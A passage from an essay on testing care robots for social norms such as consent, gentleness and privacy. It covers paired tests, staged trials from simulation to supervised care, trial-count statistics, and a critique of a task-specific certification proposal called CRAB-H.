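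Familiarity also affects ratings. Francis and colleagues pass on reports from developers that staff who looked after robots all day forgave the most errors, robotics researchers forgave fewer, and newcomers forgave the fewest. Some robots with a good safety record around their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep clear without realising it. Care staff who have worked beside a robot for a month may likewise rate it leniently and, by keeping out of its way, make it look more considerate than it is.

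A test of one encounter may not be enough either. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a hidden operator made a robotic crash cart fail in various ways while 41 people in a laboratory and a hospital used it to find supplies. As failures repeated, participants reported less confusion and more frustration. Although they were not receiving care, a resident whose robot mishears her every morning could well react the same way.

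Care recipients seldom rate the robot's behavior themselves. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disabilities the robot is for. Recruitment is hard, samples are small and transport is a problem. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of human-robot interaction research in general, found that only 18.1% of studies reported whether participants had a disability. Thirteen studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence.

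A questionnaire also excludes many of the people whose care is hardest to get right. A woman with advanced dementia may still be able to answer "Did that hurt?" straight after a wash, and someone who knows her could judge her expression from a recording. Staff could also note whether she lets the robot in the next morning, though this is a crude measure because she may have forgotten the robot or feel she has no choice.

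### Paired tests

Ratings show that something went wrong, but not always which fact the robot overlooked. Testers can identify that fact with a paired test, in which the robot does the same task twice and they change one socially relevant fact between runs.

In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) developed a method of this kind from research on language models. In one experiment, a simulated arm pushed coloured blocks according to written instructions. When the researchers reversed the direction in an instruction, for example from right to left, the policy could still push the block to the right. It would have passed a test that used only the original instruction.

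Their tests had nothing to do with care, but the method carries over easily:

| Norm | Task | First run | Second run | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | wash her left arm | she agreed and is lying silently | she agreed, then said "no more", and is lying silently | the robot stops and does not start again |
| Gentleness | wipe her forearm at 2 N | her face is relaxed | she winces | it eases off and asks whether that hurt |
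| Privacy | wash her back | the door stays shut | a visitor walks in | it covers her before carrying on |
| Personal space | carry a glass of water past her | she is standing | she is sitting in a parked wheelchair | it leaves the whole gap itself, because she cannot step aside |

In each pair, the right behaviour differs between the runs, as it does with the locked single room in the curtain example. The deference pair also tests whether the robot remembers a refusal.

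The robot should pass a pair only if it behaves properly both times. On the deference pair, a robot that always stops and one that never stops each get half the runs right but pass no pairs. A robot that decides at random also gets half the runs right but passes only a quarter of the pairs.

Some pairs should change only a fact that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the blanket. Otherwise a robot that reacts to any change would seem to recognise which changes matter. In the privacy pair, the robot might be responding to the noise of the door rather than to someone coming in, so testers could add a run in which a trolley bangs outside and nobody comes in.

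Testers can also keep the movement fixed and change its purpose, as Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did with their learned score. On the same simulated paths, a robot looking for a fire extinguisher scored close to zero at the lowest speed, whatever route it took. One carrying samples of a deadly virus lost more points for going fast and for passing close to people. A score can therefore depend on why the robot is moving. But removing urgency information from the model hardly changed its average error, so this sensitivity made little difference on ordinary trips.

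A paired test covers only the facts that somebody thought to vary. For example, a resident might agree to be washed only when her daughter is in the room. Nobody would have written a test for this until she refused to be washed when her daughter was away.

### From simulation to the bedside

Testers should check whether a robot stops when told to before they try it with a frightened patient. They can test in four stages, each checking something the previous one could not.

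1. **Simulation** is cheap enough for thousands of runs, including dangerous ones such as a person vomiting in the middle of a wash. Its weakness is that engineers invent the simulated person's reactions. Francis and colleagues recommend it for weeding out bad policies before anyone meets the robot.
2. **Manikins** add real cloth, water and weight. With pressure-sensing skin, they show how hard the robot presses and whether the sheet stays on. They cannot test deference, except by playing a recorded "no".
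3. **Actors** can refuse, hesitate, wince and change their minds on cue, then say how the robot's touch felt. Clinicians have already played patients for an exercise robot, though they can only imitate confusion.
4. **Supervised care** involves the people the robot is for. A caregiver stays within reach, ready to stop the robot and finish the wash.

The last stage, at the bedside, cannot include every pair. Testers can ask an actor to wince, but they can't hurt a resident to see whether the robot detects a wince. Staff can only record the winces that happen and check what the robot did next.

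Real deployments should also inform the laboratory tests. Francis and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers turn problems found in deployment into scenarios they can repeat in a laboratory. For example, the resident who refused when her daughter was absent would become the basis for a new pair for the actors to perform.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot gives 300 washes to actors without a single breach. If each wash has the same chance *p* of a breach and the washes are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest breach rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

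$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

So the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

At 20 washes a day, a rate of 1% means a breach about every five days, or 73 a year. The real rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To show with the same confidence that the robot averages less than one breach a year, testers would need about 3 × 7,300, or 21,900, clean washes, which would take the robot three years.

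Real trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. If the 300 washes involve ten people with 30 washes each, a robot that can't read one kind of face will fail repeatedly if someone in the group has that kind of face, and otherwise the problem won't show up. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is how similar one person's trials are. With ρ at 0.2, the 300 washes count as about 44 independent ones, and the plausible breach rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%. Washing 300 people once each would give far better evidence.

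In a test of whether a robot respects refusals, the number of trials is the number of refusals, not the number of washes. If people refuse something in one wash out of ten, 300 washes contain 30 refusals. A robot that respects all 30 could still ignore nearly one refusal in ten over the long run. If actors staged a refusal in each of the 300 washes and the robot respected them all, that upper limit would fall to one in a hundred. This is a good reason to spend most of the testing on rare, difficult moments, even though the results then no longer describe an average day.

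A rate also counts all breaches equally, but a sheet that slips for two seconds should be counted separately from a wash that continues after "stop". No affordable test can rule out rare failures to stop, so staff need to keep counting them after the robot starts work, and a caregiver should stay within reach for much longer than 300 washes.

### Certifying one task at a time

Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, propose certifying healthcare robots for particular tasks. A general score would be misleading because a robot fit to deliver meals may be unfit to lift anyone out of bed. For each task, a profile lists the required abilities, the evidence needed for each, and any conditions on the robot's use. The robot must pass every critical requirement, so excellent navigation cannot make up for poor fall detection.

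Their worked example is moving someone between a bed and a wheelchair. The last column below applies the formula above to the minimum evidence they ask for.

| Requirement | What the robot must do | Minimum evidence | Failure rate that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | react within 0.2 seconds if force strays more than 15% from the plan, and stop above 50 N | 20 transfers | 14% |
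| Falls | begin to support the person within 0.15 seconds of a tilt of more than 8° | 15 simulated events | 18% |
| Distress | pause within 0.5 seconds, and detect at least 95% of signals | 30 scenes | 10% |
| Position | finish within 5 cm and 5° of the target | 20 transfers | 14% |
| Consent | get clear consent at the start and before each new phase, and halt if unsure | 25 episodes | 11% |

This is much closer to a test of care norms than any path score is. It includes distress and consent, and a good result on one requirement can't make up for a bad result on another. The consent requirement could use the deference pair almost unchanged.

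However, the tests are too small. Eide and Holt give similar failure rates for force, falls and distress, describe the force trials as a pilot minimum, and call for monitoring after the robot starts work. If half of the 25 consent episodes are refusals, a robot that respects all 12 or so could still ignore about one refusal in five in regular use. The profile also requires fewer than one unnecessary interruption per 100 transfers, but 20 transfers are too few to show that a robot meets this limit.

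Under the proposal, at least three evaluators score each safety-critical requirement, and their agreement is measured with a statistic such as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If they don't agree well enough, the requirement is left out of the certificate and becomes a condition of use. In the example, kappa for dignity is 0.58, below the required 0.80, so the certificate doesn't cover dignity. Instead, a person must watch over the patient's dignity during every transfer, and the institution must have a way to report concerns.

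That is an honest way to handle something evaluators can't score consistently. But evaluators can agree and still be wrong. Three of them could judge a transfer dignified while the person in the sling felt humiliated, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to ask her. The proposal also sets a lower agreement threshold for consent, 0.70, because a missed signal causes less immediate physical harm. This seems a mistake, since moving someone against her will is a serious wrong even if she reaches the chair safely.

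The profile excludes anyone whose cognitive condition prevents them from giving consent. This keeps the robot away from the people it is most likely to misread, but it leaves the hardest cases in dementia care untested.

Eide and Holt have not yet evaluated any robot with CRAB-H. They say they derived its general list of abilities partly from an unpublished review of accidents, and none of the steps they describe involved asking care recipients what mattered to them. They present the kappa of 0.58 first as a supposition and later as a pilot result, so it is unclear whether anyone measured it. They have not yet run their planned full study of whether evaluators agree, which would use at least three evaluators and five task profiles. Their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so the first trial on a real robot would be more convincing if someone else ran it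 and care recipients were among the raters.
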